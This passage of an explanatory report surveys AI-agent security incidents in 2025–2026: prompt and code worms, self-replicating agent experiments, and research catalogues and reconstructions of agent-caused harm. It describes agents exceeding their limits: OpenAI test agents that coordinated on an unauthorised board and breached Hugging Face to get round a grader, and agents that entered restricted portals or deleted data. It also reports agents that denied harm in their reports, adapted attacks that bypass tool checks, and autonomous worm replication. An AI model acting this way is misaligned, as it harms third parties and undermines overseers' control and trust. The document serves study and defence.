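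*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports faster spread in a later evaluation, with each infected assistant reaching 20 new ones within one to three days. At that rate, the third round alone would infect 8,000 assistants (20 × 20 × 20) after three to nine days. But this assumes that no two people write to the same contacts and that every recipient uses a vulnerable assistant. Colleagues mostly write to each other, so a real outbreak would slow down much earlier.

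The experiments also left out the person who reads a draft before sending it. The copied prompt shows up in the draft as strange instructions, which an attentive employee would probably delete. Copying also makes the worm easier for software to detect. Cohen and colleagues wrote a filter that compares what a model reads with what it writes. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless emails.

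Researchers tested the Morris II worm only in the laboratory, on an assistant they had written themselves, and reported their findings to OpenAI and Google. MediaPost quotes their 2024 prediction that such worms would appear in real products "in the next few years".

### Prompts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a discussion site for AI agents, mainly those running on the agent program OpenClaw. According to the security company Tenable, the agents checked in every four hours to read posts and start discussions. Some of them had access to their owners' files and accounts. An instruction in a popular post could therefore reach many agents within hours, and each agent that repeated it would expose more agents to it.

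The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injections in Moltbook's first 72 hours. They included text that could make an agent upvote posts, follow accounts or send requests to other online services. Benj Edwards reported in Ars Technica that the injections made up 2.6% of the sampled posts. He also made the best-known comparison with the 1988 worm, arguing that an outbreak does not require AI models that copy themselves, because agents could pass self-copying prompts to each other.

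A flagged Moltbook post shows that someone tried to steer agents, but not that any agent obeyed the instruction or passed it on. Moltbook is therefore much weaker evidence of a spreading prompt than Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

Fortune (2026) reports that Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not check whether an account belonged to an AI system or to a person with a script. Fortune also reports that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who examined the site, said he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts. So nobody can tell from the posts alone how many of the injections, or the replies to them, came from agents.

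Moltbook's owners could have suffered a more direct attack. Nagli found that outsiders could edit existing posts through the site's database, so one person could have inserted instructions into discussions that agents were already reading. He helped Moltbook fix the vulnerability.

### Shai-Hulud

The worm that did spread between companies in this period used ordinary code. Researchers discovered it in npm packages in mid-September 2025 and called it Shai-Hulud, the name under which it published stolen data on GitHub. The name comes from the giant worms in the novel *Dune*.

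As in the attack on Nx, a script in each infected package collected credentials from the developer's computer and uploaded them to a public page. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it looked up the other packages the developer maintained, added itself to them and released new versions. Companies that used those packages then installed the worm, often through automatic updates, and it used their developers' tokens to infect more packages. The American cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 500 infected packages. Some belonged to the security company CrowdStrike.

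Every copy of Shai-Hulud followed the same fixed steps, and it did not need a language model to spread. Unit 42 thought, with moderate confidence, that the attackers had used a model to write one of its scripts, because the code contained explanatory comments and emojis. This is weak evidence, since people write such comments too, and the worm would have worked equally well if a person had written all of it. AI may also have contributed indirectly. Wiz linked Shai-Hulud to the attack on Nx three weeks earlier, in which a script used developers' own AI tools to look for secrets. The worm may have started with tokens stolen in that attack.

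A second version appeared in November 2025 and exposed data in more than 25,000 GitHub repositories. It also tried to delete the user's files if it could not steal or publish anything. The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet said that credentials exposed in this outbreak led to the theft of about $8.5 million from its customers in December. The second version also spread without a language model.

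In February 2026 the security company Socket described a similar worm, in at least 19 npm packages, that was aimed at AI tools. It collected API keys for AI models and added a fake MCP server to the settings of coding assistants, with hidden instructions to gather more credentials. It also contained a component that would have a language model rewrite the worm's code to avoid detection, but its makers had left this switched off. The worm used the assistants to steal credentials, but it still spread by publishing packages with stolen tokens.

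### Worms that choose their own attacks

A conventional worm stops spreading when owners repair the few weaknesses it can exploit. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out an attack for each computer it meets. It runs on an open model, so no AI company can cut off its access. The model was released in 2025 and fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. The researchers did not retrain the model, but they wrote software that helps it keep track of its plans, failed attempts and discovered passwords.

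A copy of the worm examines a computer, identifies a possible weakness and tries to exploit it. If an attempt fails, it changes its plan or moves on to another machine. Once it controls a computer with a powerful enough graphics processor, it installs the language model there. Copies on smaller devices send their queries to that machine. The worm therefore uses its victims' computing power, and disabling one machine doesn't stop the rest.

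The researchers tested the worm on a simulated company network of 33 virtual computers, including servers, workstations and connected devices. They ran it 15 times for seven days, without human help. On average it correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The worm also used published security notices to exploit three flaws that had become public only after the model's training ended.

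Each of the 33 machines had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software to detect or block the worm. In a real company, many machines would have no weakness the worm could exploit, and it would have to avoid detection. Guan and colleagues found that individual attacks were fragile and that the worm succeeded partly by retrying, the kind of activity monitoring software looks for. They also deliberately gave it no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) therefore treats the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, and notes that patching, isolating machines and cancelling credentials would still interrupt the spread.

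The experiment also began with the attacker already controlling a machine inside the network. It tested how the worm moves through one company and provides little evidence of how it would reach another.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) tested the copying step on its own. An agent had to break into a server through a flaw in a web application, find credentials, and start a working copy of a language model and its software there. A successful copy could then attack another server.

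| Model running the agent | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

In the GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 tests, the agents installed a copy of Qwen because they used their own models over the internet and had no access to the weights. The smaller Qwen model runs on one graphics processor and did as well as GPT-5.4, so the results are relevant to an attacker who cannot rely on a commercial service.

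On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that small AI models might be months away from copying themselves between household gadgets such as television boxes. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic based it on Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that numbered more than two million at its peak. They called the estimate rough and expected such a worm to take days to make each copy, according to AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP that nobody had independently verified the work. He considered people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat at present.

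Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team behind the laboratory worm, pointed out that a person still has to launch it. He also thinks such worms would change who is worth attacking. In an AFP interview published in The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, he gave the example of a corner coffee shop with outdated computers. Human attackers would have ignored it, but an automated attacker could use the shop's machines to reach better targets.

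### No known outbreak

No AI worm is known to have spread from one company to another in 2026, if the term means a worm that needs a language model to copy itself or choose its attacks. Giuseppe Serio, an executive at the vehicle-security company Upstream, told Tom's Guide in October that there was still no demonstrated case of one spreading across devices in the real world (*How AI worms could threaten cars and drones*). His company sells protection and would gain from an alarming answer. A slow, well-hidden worm might have escaped notice, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

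Criminals may not have needed malware that has to load a large model onto its victims' machines. Shai-Hulud reached hundreds of packages with a fixed script, which needed less computing power and was more predictable.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents crossed from one company into another without copying themselves. Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

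OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its summary that most of the activity came from an internal research model about the same scale as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

The best independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work.

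OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Because of a mistake in the test, some had impossible tasks involving a flaw that could not be exploited. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had such tasks. On the evening of 8 July, one agent set up a message board without OpenAI's authorization. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

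The agents divided the work among themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of everything assigned on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Other agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information.

The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. The agents then gained wider privileges and moved through internal systems, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). According to Philipp Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's timeline on his website, the agents entered the company's production systems on 11 July and their access ended on 13 July.

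The agents also used other companies' systems. Willison (2026) quotes Akshat Bubna, chief technology officer of the cloud company Modal, as saying that a Modal customer had left computing environments open to anyone on the internet and that the agent had used them. Bubna said Modal's own platform was not affected.

### What the agents were looking for

The first explanation, which Fortune reported in late July, was that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the ExploitGym test, and that they did not know they were hacking. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

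In August, METR concluded instead that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little reason to steal answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag and reject any they had not earned. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to get around.

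The agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognized the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. This is better evidence than the apology from Replit's agent, because these agents wrote the passages while deciding what to do, and their actions matched what they wrote. The reasoning contradicts Fortune's claim that they did not know they were hacking, but it is consistent with Carreira's view that they were not trying to cause damage.

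The records were so long that METR's investigators had AI agents do much of the reading, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

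The attack's spread among the agents resembled what Edwards had feared on Moltbook. Text written by one agent led hundreds of others to act, but this was not a worm, because OpenAI had started every agent itself. No outsider had planted the text, and the agents that read it did not have to copy it. Cohen and colleagues' filter looks for prompts that repeat themselves, so it would not have detected the attack.

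### Warnings before the break-in

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In its technical report, OpenAI describes two earlier episodes. In May, agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July their activity led to an outage in an internal system.

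Hugging Face detected the attack through its own defences, without knowing that a test was under way elsewhere. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent. From OpenAI's side the incident had no attacker, because nobody had told the agents to enter another company. Hugging Face still had to treat it as a break-in and find out what the intruder had reached.

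### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic had a similar problem to OpenAI's. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents went back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model.

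Mythos 5 also published a malicious package on PyPI, and the package ran on 15 systems. Criminals had used PyPI in March to distribute the altered versions of LiteLLM. A company that installs a harmful package faces the same clean-up whether a criminal or an agent under test published it.

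## What incident collections and controlled reconstructions show about causes

A company can't tell from single cases whether to prepare for deleted databases, stolen tokens or escaped test agents, because each case became known only when someone chose to publish it. In autumn 2026, two research teams studied larger collections of incidents. One catalogued public reports, and the other rebuilt reported incidents to test whether the named cause had produced the harm.

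### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues released the Agent Incident Registry in September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, vendor notices, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidate events. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed since 2022. To be included, an event needed at least one web page the team could open and a passage it could quote word for word. The team set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

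A quotation shows that a source made a claim, not that the claim is true, and 30 records rest on second-hand reports. One curator assigned the labels, and a second person who could see those labels checked all 487 records. That check can catch mistakes, but it can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed. The team's employer sells agent-security products. The team had planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when the team closed the collection.

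The registry sorts events by how they became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| In the wild (an attack or attempt in real use) | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure (no attacker set it off) | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure (someone reported a flaw in a product) | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Kumar and colleagues then narrowed the catalog to generative AI systems, which excluded most self-driving vehicles, and to events in which the agent itself acted. Of the 336 remaining records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

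The share of records with realized harm, about one in four, does not measure how often agents cause harm. The 336 records include only events where something went wrong or a researcher showed that it could, so agents that work without trouble never appear. The percentage also depends on who publishes. One independent research website supplied 75 of the records, none of them with realized harm. Without that website the share is 31%, and without the ten largest sources it is 40%.

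Realized harm appears in 8% of the registry's records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but the two groups contain different mixes of records. Disclosures and demonstrations, which almost never have a victim, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 autonomous agent records. Among failures without an attacker, all 4 involving assistants and 13 of the 16 involving autonomous agents caused harm. These counts are very small, but they don't support the idea that autonomy explains the gap.

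The registry is better suited to finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every case contains an attacker's instruction, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake, as happened in many of the registry's 92 safety failures. The registry can't show which safeguards would have helped, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records include no information on how any safeguard performed.

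### From reports to rebuilt incidents

Wang and colleagues tried to test causes directly with ROGUE-AI, a system they described in November 2026. They collected 253 reports, verified 244, and kept the 199 that they could rebuild without training a model and in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. These include the 72 cases of real-world harm, of which 62 involved no attacker and 2 were caused by prompt injection.

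The most common harm in the 72 cases was data loss (32), followed by data disclosure and escapes from a restricted environment (10 each). The agent had usually acted on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a copy (23 cases), or taken a serious step that a company would normally require someone to approve (21). Open disobedience, as when Replit's agent ignored a code freeze, was the main cause in only 7. The agent working in Summer Yue's inbox, by contrast, lost her instruction to only suggest deletions when it shortened its own record of the conversation.

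To test such an explanation, the team built an offline copy of the situation and a matched control that lacked only the proposed cause. For Replit, the reported cause is a database shared between development and live use. In the copy, the agent works under a code freeze on a small project with a broken search function. According to the project's notes, the tests use the live database. Running them recreates the table that holds 1,206 executives' records, so an agent that repairs the search and then runs the tests, as programmers normally do, wipes the live records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database.

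Several checks guarded against an unfair comparison. A script that acted recklessly had to cause the harm in the first copy and never in the control. Builders could not add a rule or pressure that the original report lacked, and a model from a different company reviewed each build. To check whether harm had occurred, the team used ordinary code to inspect the files and databases instead of relying on the agents' own accounts. In 77 of the 136 sessions in which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

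### Measuring the effect of a hazard

Wang and colleagues write the effect of a hazard on a given model as

τ = Pr(h | do(H)) − Pr(h | do(¬H))

Here h is the reported harm, H is the hazard that the report blames, and ¬H is the same situation without it. The first term is the probability of harm when the experimenters create the hazard, and the second is the probability when they remove it. The "do" marks that the experimenters set the condition themselves. Comparing real companies that share a database with companies that don't would be less informative, because careless companies differ from careful ones in many other ways.

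OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in 1 of 549 control sessions (0.2%). There were more control sessions because most incidents had more than one control. The estimated effect of the hazard is therefore 17.7 percentage points, so nearly all the harm came from the hazard rather than the task.

The 18% average combines situations that nearly always go wrong with others that rarely or never do. When the team repeated 15 selected incidents with GPT-5.6-luna, a clean-up script that reached the home directory caused harm in all 30 runs, while Replit's deletion did not occur in any of 60. Only a few incidents fell in between, such as unapproved edits to a wiki, which occurred in 12 of 30 runs. Differences between incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the five models explained only 2%. This suggests that a company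 will usually prevent more harm by changing what the agent can reach than by switching to another supplier's model of the same generation.

### What the five models repeated

The team rebuilt 96 of the 199 incidents in 108 versions. It ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, three times in each condition. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard ended in the reported harm, compared with at most 1% of the control sessions.

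One of the clearest cases reconstructs an incident that Australia began investigating in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered government health portals. In the reconstruction, agents had to stay out of a restricted part of a government website. Across five models, they used the browser's saved login to enter it in 14 of 15 sessions, but in none of 30 control sessions.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the rebuilt incidents, but this figure is generous. One harmful session was enough to count, and the five current models produced one in 57 of the 108 versions, or 53%. When the team reran the other 51, older or weaker models reproduced the harm in 23 with no changes to the setup, including an agent's accidental transfer of cryptocurrency worth about $441,000. Another 16 reproduced after the team gave the agent more turns or corrected the rebuilt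 situation. The 23 are useful history, but current models have mostly stopped making those mistakes.

Newer models may do better still. On a smaller set of 63 rebuilt incidents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five other models. The set is smaller partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 incidents.

| Model | No attacker | Any attacker | Injected instructions | Malicious tools or packages |
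|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did more harm in the incidents without an attacker than in those with injected instructions. This doesn't mean attackers are the smaller problem in general, because three of the five did at least slightly more harm across all attacks than in the incidents without an attacker. Malicious tools account for this, since an agent that installs a harmful extension at its user's request has little chance to notice anything wrong. When a mail tool secretly copied every message, as postmark-mcp did, sending any mail counted as harm, so the test measured the tool more than the model.

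### Published injections against newer models

Twelve of the rebuilt incidents were prompt injections that researchers had demonstrated on real products, including EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the theft of data through GitHub's connection for agents. Together they caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. The attacker's text reached the models in 108 of the 166 sessions that recorded whether it did, but the models seldom acted on it.

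Some attempts to reproduce incidents failed because the published reports left out details. ForcedLeak and CamoLeak, for example, work only if software loads an image in the agent's answer without a click. After adding the missing details, the team reproduced 8 of the 11 affected incidents with at least one model. The team never reproduced EchoLeak. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the hidden requests as attacks and refused them.

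In reruns of eight of the injections, five worked on the older GPT-4.1-mini and between zero and four worked on each of the five current models. Similarly, in the 2026 contest, attacks that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro worked much less often on its successor. But ROGUE-AI mostly replayed attacks written for an earlier product, whereas people in the contest wrote new wordings and succeeded against every model at least once. The low success rates are good evidence that published attacks become less effective over time, but poor evidence that a patient attacker would fail.

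### The rebuilt Replit and Hugging Face incidents

Across the five models, agents wiped the live records in about half the Replit sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the shared database as a cause. That rate doesn't apply to every current agent. GPT-5.6-luna wiped nothing in 66 sessions, counting the repeats, and when the team tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding products in the same situation, both stopped to ask permission because of the freeze.

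The rebuilt version also differs from the original event. According to its messages to Jason Lemkin, the original agent had run a command to change the database's structure, whereas the rebuilt agent loses the data by running tests. The experiment confirms that sharing a database is dangerous, but it does not explain why Lemkin's agent broke its instructions.

The Hugging Face break-in was harder to reconstruct because it depended on flaws in real systems. The team tested only the first step, in which agents began using a channel that nobody had assigned to them. The basic version had 70 agents in separate containers on an offline network. Half of them could not finish their task because, according to a note, their decryption key had gone to another agent by mistake. The settings included a line about a shared message board.

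Of the 35 agents without a key, 11 posted requests on the board, the first 62 seconds after the run began, and all 35 read the others' posts. In the control, the same line mentioned a read-only store instead of the board, and none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

In another run, with 100 agents, the prompt forbade messaging other workers, and 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted on the board anyway. That share was higher than in the run without the rule, but the runs aren't comparable because this prompt also included a sentence about scoring that could have pushed agents to finish. No keys changed hands, because the agents that held them never opened the board. OpenAI's agents went further. METR found that one of them had set up the board, and hundreds then joined an attack, so the reconstruction supports only the first part of that account.

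### Why the agents took the harmful step

In 164 harmful sessions of two models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, even though a file or command output had already shown it in 64 of them. The agents were doing their task and did not recognize that one ordinary step would be destructive.

To save space, Apple's iCloud can replace a file on the computer with an empty placeholder and keep the contents online. In one incident, Anthropic's office agent Cowork copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals, which destroyed the files. Of ten reconstructed deletion incidents, this was the only one in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial coding products caused harm, and each did so in all three runs. The copied placeholders passed the check that the user had provided, so the usual precautions did not help.

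Wang and colleagues also changed one thing at a time in incidents where a model had repeated the harm in 85% to 98% of baseline runs.

| Change | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note of equal length after each tool output | 83–98% |
| A note stating only the hazard | 58–82% |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
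| The task mentions the safe method | 17–60% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit case, the last kind of note told the agent that the tests would drop the live database. It worked better than repeating the rule, which fits the experience of Lemkin and Crane, whose agents broke written prohibitions. It still failed to stop some models in more than half the sessions. In 15 of 49 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22 of 49 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the latest output showed the hazard and the model took the harmful step anyway.

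The warnings also have a practical limit, because the team wrote them after a rebuilt incident had revealed the danger. To write one beforehand, somebody at PocketOS would have had to know that the token for web addresses could delete storage, and anyone who knew that would have replaced the token.

### Defences under attack

The team also ran about half the rebuilt incidents with a defence from the original report or the supplier's fix. For some of these, it wrote a second version in which the attack or hazard was designed to get around the defence. The totals below combine the sessions of all five models.

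| Defence | Harm with the defence | Harm after adapting to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The tool checks failed when they detected only the form of an action. One check blocked an agent from paths that a website had asked automated visitors to avoid. The adapted version put the data at a path missing from that list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs. A check that detected changes to a tool's description worked better. When the description changed after the user had approved the tool, harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions if the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 if it was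 tied to a digital fingerprint of the description.

Confirmation looks perfect here partly because the simulated user approved only what the task required and, unlike real employees, never got tired. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in 7 of 27 sessions, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence, but the other four models finished a larger share than they did without a defence. Data tracking, the approach behind CaMeL, let GPT-5.6-luna finish 18 of 27. It also held up best of the defences that faced an adapted attack, though in a small number of sessions.

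### What 62 of 72 leaves out

The share of real harms that had no attacker depends heavily on which events are counted. Wang and colleagues find 62 of 72, or 86%. The registry, whose records go back to 2022, lists 81 realized harms by generative agents that acted. Of these, only 34, or 42%, were failures without an attacker, and 44 were attacks in the wild.

Much of the gap probably comes from different rules about which events to include. Wang and colleagues excluded events in which the agent did what a malicious owner wanted, such as the extortion carried out with Claude Code, while the registry has a category for misuse. They also listed ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately. Adding those ten to the real harms would lower the share of harms without an attacker to 62 of 82, or 76%.

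The 72 also exclude break-ins at suppliers. The Drift thefts are left out because nobody steered an agent, although Google knew of more than 700 organizations that they might have affected. The October 2026 thefts of credentials from Railway and Fireworks are left out for the same reason. Including these thefts would add only a few entries on the attackers' side, because a theft from hundreds of companies counts as one incident, just as one person's lost inbox does. Counting affected companies instead would probably put the attackers ahead.

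Silent thefts also distort the number, because a company may never notice an attack like EchoLeak but will soon notice a missing database. Nobody knows how much of the difference between accidents and injections in the public record is due to this.

AI models did most of the labelling. Models from Anthropic and Google labelled each incident separately, and one from OpenAI settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. One of the human researchers read 30 random incidents and agreed with the labels every time. When the OpenAI model labelled the 72 real harms again without seeing the earlier labels, its labels agreed with them on whether an attacker was present in 66 cases. If all six mismatches were mistakes in the same direction, the number of harms without an attacker would be 56 or 68 instead of 62. Faulty labelling alone is therefore unlikely to overturn the finding, and the choice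 of what to count matters more.

There is good evidence that most publicly reported harm AI agents caused by their own actions in 2025 and 2026 involved no attacker. This does not mean that attackers are a minor risk to a company's AI systems as a whole.

### Cyera's 188 cases

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 incidents in which AI systems harmed an organization without an outside attacker. Halamish and Tokarev used prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to sort 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 as relevant to companies, including the 188.

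Halamish and Tokarev's categories don't add up to that total. They list 59 cases of excessive access or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real damage, which makes 218. They don't explain why the other 156 verified cases fall outside these categories. Three supposedly separate incidents each involved a $47,000 bill from an agent stuck in a loop, so one story may have been entered more than once. The registry's 115 merged duplicates show how often that can happen.

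Some entries are also doubtful examples of harm caused by an agent. The article includes the outage that Amazon disputes, and a case in which a badly configured database apparently exposed customer records from a Sears chatbot. It also describes some of PocketOS's data as permanently lost, but Railway reports a full recovery.

Of the 137 damage cases, 65 were deletions of data or code, 30 were service disruptions, 23 were quietly falsified or corrupted records, and 19 were financial losses. Deletion is also the largest group among the real harms that Wang and colleagues recorded, but both teams drew on public reports, so they may have counted many of the same events.

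Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and then a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Wang and colleagues also found a rise in incidents without an attacker, from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Neither team knows how many agents were running, so the risk per agent may not have risen. In Wang and colleagues' data, it would have stayed about the same if companies ran six times as many agents in the 2026 period.

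### Two breach reports

General breach statistics cover far more cases, but they were not designed to count failures of AI systems. Verizon's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, *2026 DBIR* (2026), covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) gives the main results, based on data from 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches, for the first time more often than with stolen credentials. Another company, such as a supplier, was involved in 48% of breaches, up 60% from the previous edition.

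The second figure fits the thefts from AI suppliers, but Verizon does not separately count breaches that came through AI systems. It does measure staff use of AI. According to the announcement, 45% of employees frequently use "unapproved" tools, up from 15%. "Unapproved" is wrong, or at least too strong, because the report itself counts regular users "authorized or not", as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). The same report found that 67% of users reached AI services on work devices through non-corporate accounts, which is closer to what Samsung had worried about in 2023.

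IBM (2026), a yearly study carried out by the Ponemon Institute, covers 602 organizations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. Just over 20% reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), which are similar to the old weaknesses behind the October thefts.

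IBM's other well-known figure is that one in four malicious breaches were "AI-enabled", meaning that the criminals used AI, mostly for fake voices or images and for malware. The victim need not have had any AI system.

According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 92% of organizations with a breach of an AI system lacked proper access controls for AI. This doesn't establish that missing controls caused the breaches, because only 40% of organizations in the study reported using such controls, so most of the others lacked them too. The article also gives an average loss of $5.89 million from prompt injection, compared with $4.99 million for breaches overall, but not the number of cases behind the prompt injection figure.

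That figure at least suggests that some injections companies report in a confidential survey never reach the public catalogs. Outsiders can't check whether the respondents identified the cause correctly, and IBM sells security products. Cybersecurity Dive reports from the same study that AI tools used without approval played some part in 43% of security incidents. That number is even harder to interpret, because the tools could have been anything from the cause to a side issue.

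| Source | Figure | Counted among | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 81 of 336 with realized harm | Public records of agents that acted | Agents that ran without trouble |
| Wang and colleagues | 62 of 72 without an attacker | Reported harms from an agent's own action | Unreported harms, and harms by other routes |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 without an attacker | Public reports | The number of agents in use |
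| Verizon | 48% involving another company | Confirmed breaches | Companies without a breach, and a count of breaches through AI systems |
| IBM | Just over 20% with an attack on AI | 602 organizations with a breach | Companies without a breach |

Every percentage in the table is a share of incidents that had already happened or of failures that researchers had shown were possible. Suppose 500 of 10,000 companies suffer a breach in a year. If one in five of those breaches targets an AI system, 100 companies are affected, or 1%. If 2,000 companies suffer a breach, the same one in five gives 400 companies, or 4%. IBM's figure is consistent with both. Estimating the risk of running an agent would also require knowing how many of the 10,000 companies had one.

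## What companies, suppliers, insurers and governments changed in response

Nobody yet knows how often AI agents fail, so companies and governments have mostly reacted to individual incidents. Suppliers whose products had lost a customer's data made the quickest changes.

### Separate databases and delayed deletions

In July 2025, days after Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live records, the company began testing separate databases for development and live use, as Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports. Every Replit app now has both. The agent can edit the development database but can only read the live one, through a copy that Replit keeps up to date. When a developer publishes a new version, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy, and changes the live database only after the developer approves.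 If someone deletes a whole live database by mistake, Replit's support staff can recover it within seven days.

Replit still deletes a table's contents if a new version renames the table and the developer doesn't confirm the rename when publishing. Some older apps also shared a database with their copies, because copying an app had copied the address of its database. Replit shut these databases down only on 8 June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, considers the lack of an enforceable code freeze a continuing problem on all vibe coding platforms.

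The separation made development somewhat less convenient. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one developer called it "honestly a little annoying" and asked for the old arrangement back. Another user suggested connecting the live app to the development database, which would restore the setup that put Lemkin's data at risk.

After the PocketOS case, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. It now delays the deletion of backups as well, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway had heard about the problem before. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the interface programs use was immediate and permanent, as the documentation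 stated.

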